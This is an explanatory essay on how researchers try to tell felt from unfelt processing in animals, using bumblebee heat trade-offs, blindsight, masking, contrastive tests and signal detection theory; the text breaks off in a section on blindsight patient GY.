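# The zombie problem in sentience research: can contrasts in performance tell felt from unfelt processing?

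## What is the zombie problem?

The zombie problem is a difficulty in the scientific study of animal sentience, the capacity of animals to have experiences. An animal may perceive, learn and choose in ways that accompany experience in people, yet feel nothing. Researchers have tried to address this with tests adapted from research on human perception, where people perform some tasks differently depending on whether they are aware of a stimulus. But an animal without experience might show the same difference.

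Bees avoiding a hot surface illustrate how the difficulty arises. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave bumblebees a choice of four feeders, two of each colour. Feeders of one colour held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the others held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. After a first round with every feeder at room temperature, the experimenters heated the two feeders of the first colour to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee. When both colours offered 40 per cent, the share of feeding at the heated pair fell from a half to about three tenths. When the cool feeders offered weaker sugar, the bees went to the hot ones more. The bees relied on learned cues without trying each feeder first, so Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the brain weighed the heat against the sugar.

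The heat may hurt the bees, which put up with it for good sugar, or they may only detect it. Biologists call the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli nociception, and it can occur without felt pain. A nervous system could register the heat, weigh it against the value of the sugar and steer the bee accordingly, all without feeling. Both hypotheses predict that bees will avoid the hot feeders, and will avoid them less as the alternative gets worse. An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. If a bee that feels heat and a bee that merely detects it are equally likely to make this trade-off, the experiment leaves the odds unchanged. Anyone who counts it as evidence of pain therefore needs a reason to think a feeling bee would be more likely to behave this way. Gibbons and colleagues call the result consistent with a capacity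 for pain, but not formal proof of it.

To feel something, in the sense used here, is to have phenomenal consciousness, or experience, which means that there is something it is like for the subject to be in a state. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 about what it is like to be a bat. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block contrasted this with access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and controlling action, whether or not anyone feels it. The bumblebees had information about heat and sugar available for at least a simple sort of choice, but that doesn't settle whether the heat felt like anything to them. The two kinds of consciousness may still be connected in fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares them to fever and influenza: a doctor can conceive of either without the other, but fever is still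 evidence of influenza. How good access is as evidence of experience depends on how the two are related, which researchers disagree about.

"Sentience" is ambiguous too. In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch (2022) distinguish a broad sense, the capacity for any experience, from a narrow one, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. An animal that consciously saw colours but never enjoyed or suffered anything would be sentient only in the broad sense. Animal welfare law is mostly concerned with the narrow sense, and so is the question about hot feeders. But the best-developed methods for separating conscious from unconscious processing deal with vision, and a positive result from them would be evidence of sentience in the broad sense.

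### Two kinds of zombie

In philosophy, "zombie" usually means a being exactly like one of us in all physical and behavioural respects but without consciousness, as Kirk describes it in *Zombies and Consciousness*. This is a stranger idea than an unfeeling bee. A philosophical zombie would complain of toothache and argue about the nature of the mind. No experiment could identify it, because any measurement of its brain, words or reaction times would by definition match that of its conscious twin. Philosophers discuss such beings to argue about physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and can do so without believing that any exist.

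Natural zombies, if there are any, are real animals that perceive, learn and act without experience. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch 2020) uses the term for what some authors take insects to be, "cognitively sophisticated creatures with no conscious experiences". These authors often argue that engineers could build a robot to do the impressive things insects do, and that we would not think the robot conscious for that reason. Unlike a philosophical zombie, a natural zombie need not duplicate any conscious being. Bees have different brains from ours and do different things with them, and if they lack experience, they may well process information differently in some way that goes along with the lack. Whether they have experience is therefore an empirical question, though a hard one. A critic who answers every animal experiment by invoking the philosophical zombie has not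 found a fault in the experiment, since the same reply would work against an experiment on another person.

There is less reason to doubt that other people feel than that other animals do. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out the reasoning in 1894 as two inductive steps, from oneself to other people and from people to other animals. The first step is easier to justify because other people have the same kind of body and brain, and they talk. Someone who burns a hand pulls it away, says that it hurts, describes the pain the next day and asks for a painkiller. After taking it, they complain less and nurse the hand less. Any one of these signs could mislead, but they are consistent with each other and with what onlookers know from their own burns.

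Animals can't report their experiences, and they are less like us than other people are. A bee has about a million neurons against a human's 86 billion, it has no cerebral cortex, and its lineage split from the vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. Fish are more closely related to us, but the argument over them is similar. Trout injected with acetic acid rub their lips against the tank and eat less, and morphine greatly reduces these effects. Sceptics answer that fish lack a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with experience in humans. Colin Klein, reviewing Michael Tye's book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, points to another difference between humans and animals. When someone writhes on the ground clutching an ankle, we already have many reasons to think that person can feel things, and this pain is just one more instance. Whether a bee can feel anything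 is still in dispute, so a single pain-like act would have to establish much more. Klein has nevertheless argued elsewhere that insects do have experiences.

### Perception without reported experience

The unfelt hypothesis about bees is more than a bare possibility because there is evidence that people can perceive something and respond to it while reporting no experience of it.

Some of that evidence comes from masking, which means hiding a brief stimulus from awareness by showing another just before or after it. Birch describes an experiment in which Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, followed by a target. The task was to report whether the target was on the left or the right. People responded faster when it was on the side an arrowhead had pointed to, whether or not a mask came straight after the arrowhead. The masked arrowheads were subliminal, which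 means below the point at which people say they perceived a stimulus. The unmasked ones were supraliminal, or above that point.

Blindsight can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, but when asked to guess where a light flashed there, they are right far more often than chance. Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026), in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, add that such patients can distinguish kinds of motion and wavelengths of light, and can avoid obstacles. Most researchers take blindsight and masking to show perception without awareness, though Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues for starting from the assumption that all perception is conscious.

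Some animal behaviours therefore lose their value as evidence of consciousness. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, makes this point about turning towards an object and following it with the eyes. Blindsight patients do both for objects in their blind field, so neither behaviour is a sign of consciousness in an animal. The same goes for anything else that people turn out to do without awareness. However, each of these cases comes from a person who is otherwise conscious, who hears the instructions and sees the rest of the room. The cases show that some perception and some action can go on unfelt, but not that an animal could run its whole life that way.

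### Are bees natural zombies?

Two philosophers have debated this problem using the honeybee as an example. Michael Tye argued in 2000 that bees are conscious, based on a theory of experience in which a sensory state is conscious if it is poised to shape the animal's beliefs and desires directly. Caterpillars have a small stock of behaviours, each of which follows automatically from its trigger. On Tye's view, they have no beliefs to shape, so they feel nothing. He counts honeybees as conscious because they learn which shapes and colours bring a reward, steer by landmarks, and change their behaviour in light of what they have learned.

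In *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, Allen-Hermanson (2008) replies with a dilemma. If bees do not have beliefs in the relevant sense, Tye's theory implies that they feel nothing. If they do, the standard for belief is so low that blindsight plausibly meets it too, even though blindsight is not conscious. Meeting the standard then cannot be what makes a perception conscious, so the theory needs revision.

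Much depends on how capable blindsight is, and Allen-Hermanson collects evidence that it is more capable than people tend to assume. Patients improve with practice. A word such as "river" or "money", shown in the blind field, can influence how a patient understands the spoken word "bank". The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent years studying Helen, a monkey without a primary visual cortex. She could walk about without bumping into things, pick a currant off the floor and sometimes aim ahead of a scurrying cockroach, though she could not recognise familiar objects. Bees, meanwhile, have odd limitations. They learn a flower's odour only while sitting on the flower, and they tend to sting whatever is moving fast, apparently without keeping track of who provoked them. Allen-Hermanson suspects that bees respond to fragments of a scene, such as edges and movement, without combining them into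 objects, and that there is nothing it is like to be a bee.

This is a strong objection to Tye's theory but a weaker case for unfeeling bees, because showing that flexible learning is not enough for experience does not show that bees lack experience. That conclusion requires bee vision to resemble blindsight closely, and the resemblance looks weaker now than it did in 2008. Tamietto and colleagues point out that blindsight tends to be inflexible and does not combine well with the other senses, whereas bees learn complex patterns, sort stimuli by abstract relations, and recognise by touch an object they have learned by sight. Some of their comparisons are still predictions, since nobody has yet tested bees and blindsight patients on the same task. These differences would not prove that bees see consciously, either. A patient with a damaged visual cortex has lost much visual processing along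 with awareness, so a task the patient fails may not require experience.

Allen-Hermanson also proposed an experiment with bees. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side can touch the spot where a light appeared on their blind side, but when they also have a button for "no light", they press it for those same lights. A bee could learn to land on whichever pad lights up, and then to fly to a blue pad for "signal" or a yellow one for "blank". On this proposal, a natural zombie should be able to locate the light but fail to categorise it. A bee's failure would be harder to interpret than the monkeys'. The monkeys use the "no light" button correctly on their sighted side, so they clearly understand the task. A bee has no sighted side for comparison, and it might fail simply because it could not learn the colour rule.

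Tye's later argument does not depend on his theory of experience. He argues that because pain causes a complex pattern of behaviour in people, a similar pattern in another creature is a reason to infer the same cause, unless something defeats the inference. "Like effect, so like cause", as Tye (2016) puts it in *Are insects sentient?*. His example is an experiment by Melissa Bateson and others in which honeybees that had been shaken responded pessimistically to ambiguous stimuli, as anxious people do. Bateson's group said only that the bees were in a state that functions like anxiety. Tye (2016), writing on his own website, rejects the distinction between such a state and felt anxiety. He argues that either the shaking made the bees anxious or it did not, and if it did they felt anxious, "for occurrent anxiety is a feeling". This shifts the dispute to whether the bees were anxious at all.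 Someone who thinks that bees are natural zombies can agree that anxiety is a feeling and deny that the bees had it, since an unfelt state that did the same job would produce the same pessimistic responses.

Tye himself doubted that insects feel pain. He wrote that they do not protect injured parts, and that locusts have gone on feeding while mantises ate them. The claim about injured parts no longer holds, at least for bees. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched bees on one antenna with a probe at 65 °C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other for less than one second. Bees touched with an unheated probe showed no significant difference. But the grooming can be read in the same two ways as the avoidance of hot feeders, and the experimenters say that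 nobody can yet be certain whether such behaviour includes the unpleasantness of pain.

Birch objects that "like effect, so like cause" depends on what counts as a defeater, a fact that blocks the inference. Rat spinal cords surgically disconnected from the brain can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus, and so can a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Hardly anyone would infer pain from that alone. But explaining why a missing brain blocks the inference when a missing cortex does not requires a theory of what consciousness depends on, and there is no agreed theory. Morgan's rule sets the opposite default, telling psychologists not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain the act. More experiments of the same kind, such as those with bees and hot plates, will not settle which default to adopt.

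Masking offers a different sort of evidence because it allows a comparison within one subject. When a mask follows an arrowhead, a person stops reporting the arrowhead, though it still has effects. Without the mask, the person reports the arrowhead again, and what they can do also changes. An experimenter can put an animal in the same two conditions and see whether its performance changes too. If it does, the animal might experience the stimulus in only one condition, in both, or in neither. The question is what we can infer about an animal's experience when it performs differently in two conditions that, in humans, differ in awareness.

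## How does a contrastive test work?

A contrastive test compares performance with and without awareness of a stimulus. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed such comparisons into a general method, which he called contrastive analysis. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) proposed comparing well-established conscious phenomena with closely similar unconscious ones, so that the differences would constrain any theory of consciousness. In an example from *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997), you say a word silently to yourself and let it fade. You can still recall it accurately for about ten seconds, so your brain must have kept it after you stopped being conscious of it. Since the word is the same before and after it fades, you can ask what being conscious of it added.

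The reasoning behind a contrastive test is that scientists can study something only if they can compare its presence with its absence. Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, point out that the concept of gravity would have been useless to Newton if he had been unable to imagine zero gravity. They also admit that the absence of consciousness is hard to establish. If people accurately describe a word on a screen, we can assume they experienced it. If they can't, they may still have experienced it, but too briefly or vaguely to remember. Baars and McGovern favour a practical answer from the psychologists Jacoby and Kelley, which is to tell people to avoid a response and see whether they can. Someone who has to finish "Lyndon John..." quickly without naming a man, and blurts out "Johnson", probably made the association with a man unconsciously.

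### The word-stem task

Much research on unconscious perception has relied on above-chance performance. As with the masked arrowheads, a stimulus that people deny seeing still influences their responses. In 1986, the psychologists Cheesman and Merikle proposed a more demanding standard, which was to look for qualitative differences between the effects of conscious and unconscious stimuli (Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans, 2023, *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience*).

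*Unconscious Perception* (Debner and Jacoby, 1994) explains what is wrong with the older approach. In one earlier experiment, people saw a word for an instant between two other words, and then completed a word stem such as "ela" with whatever came to mind. If the hidden word was "elastic", they were more likely to answer "elastic", even though they said they hadn't seen it. But they may have seen it on some trials and failed to say so. Seeing the word and registering it unconsciously would both make that answer more likely, so the result can't show which happened.

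Debner and Jacoby flashed a word on a screen, then asked people to complete a stem with any word *except* that one. Suppose SPICE flashes, followed by the stem SPI. Someone who saw SPICE can avoid it and answer SPIKE. Someone who registered SPICE without consciously seeing it doesn't know which word to avoid, and SPICE is now more likely to come to mind. Conscious perception should therefore make people give the flashed word less often than if it hadn't been shown, and unconscious perception should make them give it more often.

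Twenty students took part in the first experiment. When the hidden word did not fit the stem, they completed it with the target word 34 per cent of the time, which served as the baseline. When the target itself had appeared for half a second, they gave it only 10 per cent of the time, so they understood the instruction and could follow it. When it had appeared for 50 milliseconds, they gave it 50 per cent of the time. The sceptic's explanation does not fit this result, because students who had seen the word would have given it less often than the baseline.

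Another possible explanation is that a student saw the hidden word for an instant and forgot it in the second before the stem appeared. Debner and Jacoby accept that forgetting may play some part, but do not think it very important to separate unconscious perception from unconscious memory. They are concerned with whether people are aware of an influence when it operates. But the distinction is important for anyone asking about experience, since a word that someone saw and forgot was still felt.

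The students also did the task under the opposite instruction, to use the hidden word if they could. They then gave it 63 per cent of the time after the short flash and 96 per cent after the long one. Debner and Jacoby used the two instructions together to estimate how much each kind of perception contributed. Let C be the probability that a student consciously perceives the word, and U the probability that the word comes out anyway when the student does not. The student then gives the hidden word with these probabilities:

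- told to use it: C + (1 − C) × U
- told to avoid it: (1 − C) × U

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, which for the short flash is 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13. Dividing 0.50 by 1 − 0.13 then gives a U of about 0.57, well above the baseline of 0.34. The calculation assumes that conscious and unconscious perception influence answers independently. It also defines conscious perception as whatever lets people follow the instruction, which is closer to access consciousness than to experience. The two usually go together in people who can talk about what they saw, but whether they do in animals is the question at issue.

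### What different contrasts can exclude

The simplest contrast is a difference in performance, such as fewer errors after a long flash than after a short one. By itself, this difference rules out few explanations. A security camera also detects fewer intruders in fog, because the same process is getting a poorer signal.

A crossover effect, in which the same cue helps performance when people notice it and harms performance when they don't, rules out more alternative explanations. *Parallels between Perception without Attention and Perception without Awareness* (Merikle and Joordens, 1997) reports one with colours. Students saw the word RED or GREEN in grey letters, then a row of red or green symbols, and pressed a button for the symbols' colour. The word named the wrong colour on three quarters of the trials, so the best strategy was to expect the other colour. Students in one group saw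 a mask 167 milliseconds after the word appeared, and they used this strategy, responding faster when word and colour disagreed. In the other group, the mask followed after 33 milliseconds, too soon for most people to notice the word, and students responded faster when word and colour agreed.

If the subliminal condition only weakened the helpful effect seen in the supraliminal one, it should help less but not do harm. A crossover is therefore evidence against that explanation. It could still come from two processes that need different amounts of signal. For example, a habit of matching words to colours might need only a faint signal, while a learned expectation needs a strong one. This possibility is a version of the signal-strength confound, in which a contrast arises because one stimulus is stronger, not because it is consciously perceived.

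Researchers often call such results double dissociations, but Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, reserves the term for the stricter case in which two manipulations have complementary effects on two outcomes. For example, in both humans and monkeys, damage to the temporal lobes impairs kinds of memory that people experience consciously, whereas damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, impairs kinds that are often not conscious. If the first kind of memory were just more fragile, any damage that harmed the second should also harm the first. A strict double dissociation rules out that explanation and is good evidence of two separate systems, but it does not show that either system produces experience.

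The word-stem and colour tasks are crossovers in this terminology, because each experiment varied one thing and measured one kind of response. Crump and Birch (2022) keep the looser usage but acknowledge the narrower one in *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*.

Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, consider experiments with two measures: a direct measure of awareness, such as how well people identify a masked stimulus, and an indirect measure of its influence, such as how much it speeds their responses. Most studies look for a simple dissociation, in which the stimulus has an influence even though people identify it no better than chance. This shows unconscious processing only if the direct measure detects every trace of relevant awareness. Researchers can avoid the need for chance performance by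 showing that the stimulus has a larger effect on the indirect measure than on the direct one, but they must then put both measures on one scale and assume that the direct measure is at least as sensitive as the indirect one.

Schmidt and colleagues define a double dissociation as a case where one manipulation moves a direct measure of awareness and an indirect measure of processing in opposite directions. In some masking experiments, lengthening the gap between stimulus and mask makes people worse at identifying the stimulus but increases its influence on their responses. The kind of awareness that the direct measure picks up can't be causing that increase, even if the measure is imperfect. This design is hard to use with animals because it needs a direct measure of awareness. Unless a trained response can stand in for a report, an experimenter has only the animal's performance to go on,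 which is why crossovers are attractive for animal research.

### From people to animals

The inference from a contrastive test to consciousness in an animal has this form:

1. In humans, one pattern of performance goes with awareness of a stimulus, and another pattern goes with its absence.
2. The animal shows both patterns.
3. The same patterns have the same kind of cause.
4. So the animal has both conscious and unconscious perception.

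Evidence about premise 1 comes from people, including evidence on whether they really experienced nothing in the subliminal condition and on which abilities depend on awareness. A second version of Merikle and Joordens's colour task complicates the premise. They left the word on the screen for 300 milliseconds without a mask and made half the students listen for runs of odd numbers at the same time. The distracted students were faster when word and colour agreed, like the students with the early mask, while the others were faster when word and colour disagreed. Merikle and Joordens take this as a sign that distraction and masking both reduce awareness. But the patterns might instead follow attention, which usually accompanies awareness. In that case, an animal that showed both patterns would give us evidence of attention, and we would need a further argument to get from attention to experience.

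Experiments on animals, mainly cueing tests on macaques, test Premise 2. Premise 3 is the principle "like effect, so like cause" that Tye applied to bees. Evidence about signal strength is relevant to Premise 3, because a stronger signal might produce the contrast in an animal even if awareness produces it in people. It also matters that both of the animal's ways of processing might be unfelt. Hampton and Jackson argue that nobody has yet given a convincing, testable account of what consciousness does in causing behaviour. Without one, it is hard to say why a pattern that comes from awareness in people must come from awareness elsewhere.

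Premises 1 and 3 support the conclusion only if awareness helps cause the human pattern. If awareness only accompanies the cause of the pattern, an animal could share that cause without the awareness.

### Why contrasts rank high

The philosopher Leonard Dung relies on the same principle but asks what makes some applications of it stronger than others. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, sets out eight desirable features of a test. Three concern resemblance to humans:

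- the behaviour is human-like and not a simple reflex
- human studies indicate that it depends on consciousness
- the animal processes stimuli in two ways that match human conscious and unconscious perception

Three more features come from theories of consciousness: evidence of selective attention, of complex integration of information, and of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own mental states. The remaining two improve tests that already have some of these features. An experimenter can use masking or a similar technique to change awareness while changing the stimulus as little as possible, and can check whether several supposed signs of consciousness appear and disappear together.

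The bumblebees' choice between heat and sugar doesn't show whether the bees felt anything, because the test didn't contrast conscious with unconscious processing. Dung counts such trade-offs as more than reflexes and thinks they may require an animal to integrate information, especially when it relies on memory, as these bees did. But there is no direct evidence that people need consciousness to make trade-offs. Flexible-looking actions are not enough to show consciousness either, since people can drive while sleepwalking, and unconscious vision can guide a precise grasp.

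A better test uses behaviour that does seem to need consciousness in people. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a subject learns to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time. Some experiments indicate that people learn the link only if they consciously perceive the stimuli. But Dung notes that the animal studies never compared supraliminal with subliminal stimuli. They show that an animal can learn across a gap, but not whether it would have learned just as well from a stimulus it did not consciously perceive.

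A contrastive test makes that comparison in the animal itself. It also shows a distinctive effect of unconscious processing, so the animal has to match people's failures as well as their successes. For these reasons, Dung considers a matching crossover the best kind of behavioural evidence found so far.

Under the "like cause" principle, we should prefer one explanation to two, so we shouldn't suppose that consciousness causes a behaviour in people and something else causes it in animals. But if people sometimes produce the same behaviour unconsciously, we already know of two causes, and Dung argues that simplicity no longer favours the conscious one. A crossover helps because the two causes produce different results. If unaware people consistently respond one way and aware people the opposite way, we have some reason to associate the second response with awareness. This makes contrasts better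 than most rival tests, though how much better depends on the animal. Dung holds that arguments from analogy are weaker for animals that are biologically more distant from us, so a bee would have to match us more strikingly than a monkey to justify the same confidence.

### Must a sentient animal also process things unconsciously?

Dung treats a contrast as one strong kind of evidence among several. Ivanchei and colleagues go further and say that showing a system is sentient requires showing both conscious and unconscious processing in it. They were responding to an article describing plant behaviour that might involve sentience. Plants can't report experiences, and Ivanchei and colleagues don't think a plant's cognitive abilities are reliable evidence by themselves.

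Ivanchei and colleagues' theoretical argument is that the major theories explain consciousness by contrasting it with unconscious processes. According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialised modules work unconsciously, and consciousness arises when a network lets them share information. On higher-order theories, activity in the visual cortex that represents a bottle becomes conscious when the brain also represents itself as seeing the bottle, and this further representation is unconscious. On recurrent processing theory, processing stays unconscious until signals feed back from later stages to earlier ones. The methodological argument is that contrasts have worked in human research, where conscious and unconscious processing have produced different and even opposite effects, and that researchers have begun to use them with animals. For plants, they suggest comparing stimuli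 that have only local effects with stimuli that lead to a larger coordinated movement.

A sentient animal will fail the test if it feels every stimulus that influences its behaviour. As an experimenter shortens a flash of light, the animal's experience grows dimmer and its performance gets worse, until both disappear together. It never shows a crossover, because it has no unconscious perception to push its behaviour the other way. An animal that felt nothing could fail in the same way, so we cannot infer from failure whether an animal is sentient.

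The theoretical argument that Ivanchei and colleagues give does not establish their requirement. This holds even if the requirement is only for demonstrating sentience, not for having it, as they could fairly reply. The theories imply that some processing in a conscious brain is unconscious, but not that this processing produces behaviour of its own for an experimenter to observe. The imagined animal could have a great deal of unconscious processing between its eyes and its experience. Recurrent processing theory also does not rule out a brain that feeds back every signal strong enough to influence behaviour.

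The methodological argument is better, because without a contrast it is hard to tell which of an animal's abilities depend on experience. However, besides contrasts between two ways of perceiving a stimulus, Baars and McGovern list contrasts between waking and sleep, coma or general anaesthesia. An animal that felt everything while awake might still provide these comparisons, though they would be less informative because anaesthesia changes so much else.

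The suggestion about plants has a different weakness. In people, we learn from reports which pattern goes with awareness. No human result links a local reaction to unawareness and a coordinated movement to experience, so a difference between the two in a plant would not really satisfy premise 2. It would show that the plant has two kinds of response, but would not indicate that either was felt.

Dung is more cautious and holds that passing a good test should raise our confidence that an animal is conscious more than failing should lower it, since an animal may fail because it lacks the necessary intelligence or behaves unlike us.

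People might even resemble the imagined animal if all perception is conscious. Phillips also explores this hypothesis in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*. The students who were shown SPICE for 50 milliseconds would then have either experienced it faintly or not perceived it at all, even though it influenced their answers. They would still be sentient, but premise 1 would need rewriting because the experiment would not have compared conscious with unconscious perception.

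## How can we tell that a person did not consciously perceive something?

Contrastive tests on animals rely on human experiments in which people seem to have perceived a stimulus unconsciously. No instrument can detect the absence of experience, so researchers infer it from what people say they saw or from how well they do on a task. These two methods often give different results. If people in the "unconscious" condition actually had faint experiences, an animal that behaves as they did may have faint experiences too.

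### Objective and subjective thresholds

The subjective threshold is the stimulus level at which people begin to say that they perceived something. The objective threshold is the level at which they begin to do better than chance when forced to choose between answers, such as whether a line tilted left or right. The subjective threshold is often higher, so there is a range where people deny seeing the line but still judge its tilt better than chance. Perception in this range is unconscious by the subjective standard but conscious by the objective one.

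Whether an experiment finds unconscious perception can depend on the threshold it uses. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, describe two studies by Cheesman and Merikle, who briefly showed people the name of a colour and measured how it affected their responses to a patch of colour. In the first, words below the objective threshold had no effect. In the later study, they used a subjective threshold and found an effect. But they counted a word as below this threshold if people reported seeing it less than 55 per cent of the time, so people may have seen it on many of the trials.

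An objective standard can be too strict, because unconscious perception might help people choose the right answer, in which case doing better than chance does not show awareness. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, add that researchers who want performance at chance may make a stimulus so weak that it has no unconscious effects either. The standard can also be too lenient, because someone who can't tell whether a masked face was male or female may still have seen its eyes. People who take the awareness test at the end of a long session may also be too tired or bored to do their best.

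Short awareness tests are another weakness. In 12 studies that Stockart and colleagues cite, researchers used an average of 82 trials to test awareness of the stimulus and 335 to measure its effects. On a test with 82 trials and two possible answers, someone whose true success rate is 55 per cent will usually not score significantly above chance, so an experimenter could easily conclude that they are guessing.

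A subjective standard relies on people's own accounts, which seems right for something as subjective as experience. But two people with the same faint experience can describe it differently. One says "I saw something", while the other says "no" because they want to be sure. They differ in their criterion, the amount of internal evidence they require before saying "I saw it".

### How a cautious observer can seem to perceive unconsciously

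Signal detection theory separates how well people can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to say that they did. It assumes that on each trial, looking at the screen produces some amount of internal evidence that a stimulus is there. Noise in the nervous system makes this amount vary from trial to trial, even when the screen is blank. In the simplest version, the evidence on blank trials follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stimulus shifts the whole curve towards higher values. The size of this shift, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime").

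Consider an observer with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.5. The evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on trials with a stimulus, and the observer says "I saw it" only when it exceeds 1.5. Let Φ(x) stand for the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Then:

- With no stimulus, the observer says "I saw it" on 1 − Φ(1.5), or about 7 per cent, of trials.
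- With a stimulus, the criterion is half a standard deviation above the mean, so the observer says "nothing there" on Φ(0.5), or about 69 per cent, of trials.

Now the experimenter shows the same observer two intervals, only one of which contains the stimulus, and asks which one it was. The observer can choose the interval with more evidence, without needing a criterion. On average, the evidence is higher by 1 in the interval with the stimulus. Because both intervals are noisy, the difference in evidence has a standard deviation of √2. The observer is therefore right on about 76 per cent of trials, which is Φ(1/√2).

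A single stream of evidence and a cautious criterion lead the observer to usually deny that there is a stimulus but usually find it, which looks like unconscious perception. The 76 per cent accuracy does not depend on the trials where the evidence was strong enough for the observer to say "I saw it". If we count only the pairs where the observer would have said "nothing there" to both intervals, about 71 per cent of the choices are still correct.

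If the criterion drops from 1.5 to 0.5, the same observer denies the stimulus on only 31 per cent of trials, while accuracy with two intervals stays at 76 per cent. Experimenters can check for caution by adding catch trials, which contain no stimulus. With the criterion at 1.5, the observer says "I saw it" on 31 per cent of stimulus trials and 7 per cent of catch trials. From these rates, experimenters can calculate that the criterion is 0.5 standard deviations above the stimulus mean and 1.5 above the blank mean. The difference is d′, which is 1.

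A cautious criterion might even produce the crossover in the word-stem task. Suppose a student has enough evidence of SPICE to bring the word to mind, but not enough to meet their criterion for treating it as the word to avoid. The student will then give SPICE more often than if it had never appeared. Signal detection theory does not specify whether evidence below the criterion comes with a faint experience or none.

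### Experiments that control for the criterion

One way around the problem is to ask people to compare two presentations instead of asking whether they saw anything. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, showed nine people two brief presentations on each trial. One contained a faint striped patch, tilted left or right, with masks before and after it, and the other contained only the masks. People judged the tilt in both, even though one had no patch, and bet on the judgement they felt more confident about. If they perceived the tilt unconsciously, they should judge it better than chance but feel that they were guessing, and so bet on the blank presentation as often as the one with the patch.

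As soon as people could judge the patch's tilt better than chance, they could also bet better than chance. When they got the tilt right 75 per cent of the time, they bet on the interval with the patch about 69 per cent of the time. This shortfall need not mean that they were partially unaware of the patch. Peters and Lau calculated that an ideal observer with full access to its own evidence would show it too, because judging the tilt involves the noise in one interval, whereas comparing confidence involves the noise in both. Three of the nine people repeated the experiment with feedback, knowing that one interval was blank, and the results were much the same.

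Peters and Lau added noise to the ideal observer's bets to imitate people with poorer access to their own evidence. The noise made the model fit the results less well, but a small amount reduced the variance explained only from 56.5 to 56.3 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large gap between perception and awareness than against a small one. It also did not test priming, in which a stimulus affects responses to something else.

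Balsdon and Clifford asked whether conscious perception alone could explain a difference in thresholds. They and three other experienced observers saw the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 for about 8 milliseconds each, followed by a mask. In separate blocks, the observers judged whether a digit had appeared at all, whether it was greater than 5, and whether it was round or straight. When the delay before the mask was intermediate, they were better at judging the digits than at detecting them, even after a correction for their response criteria. Earlier researchers had taken such differences as evidence that people can judge what they have not consciously seen.

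Balsdon and Clifford then fitted models in which observers answer correctly if they see the digit and guess if they do not. The best of these explained 93 per cent of the variance, compared with 87 per cent for a similar model that allowed the judgements to draw on unconscious evidence. The best model allowed some digits to be harder to see than others, which seems to have helped because observers had most trouble with 1, followed by 7. Both are straight, so someone who missed the digit and guessed "straight" would often be right.

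The result shows that conscious perception and guessing could have produced the pattern, but not that they did. The comparison between the two models was also uneven. The unconscious model did not allow visibility to vary by digit, which may explain some of the conscious model's advantage.

The bets in Peters and Lau's experiment had a different limitation. People could have bet well just by noticing that one interval contained something, without being aware of its tilt. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, avoided this by putting a stimulus in both intervals. Twelve people saw two short vertical lines, one above the other, in each interval. In one interval, the upper line was slightly to the left or right of the lower one, and in the other the lines were aligned. People judged the direction of the offset in each interval, then said in which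 interval the offset was more visible.

Some of the results looked like unconscious perception. When the lines appeared for just under a millisecond without a mask, people got the direction of the offset right 55 per cent of the time, which was better than chance. But they picked the interval containing the offset only 47 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. Amerio and colleagues then applied a stricter check. If people were completely unaware of the offset, they should get its direction right equally often whether or not they picked the correct interval. With displays of 1.15 milliseconds, they got the direction right 62 per cent of the time when they had picked the correct interval and 53 per cent when they had not. For the shorter display, the difference was smaller and the evidence weaker. With masks, the results at the shortest delay were inconclusive.

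Models in which people had slightly imperfect access to their own evidence predicted the results a little better than models with perfect access. Amerio and colleagues conclude that they found some behavioural signs of unconscious perception but no conclusive evidence. They also cite Elosegi and colleagues, who used a similar design and found that people could unconsciously perceive whether a stream of images showed mostly living or mostly nonliving things. Unconscious perception may therefore exist in healthy people, but it is harder to demonstrate than the older experiments suggested.

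### Is blindsight unconscious?

In blindsight, the gap between what patients say and what they can do is much larger. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He reported no vision to his right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. But he could tell which of two intervals contained a flashing black circle on that side and, in some conditions, judge the direction of movement almost perfectly.

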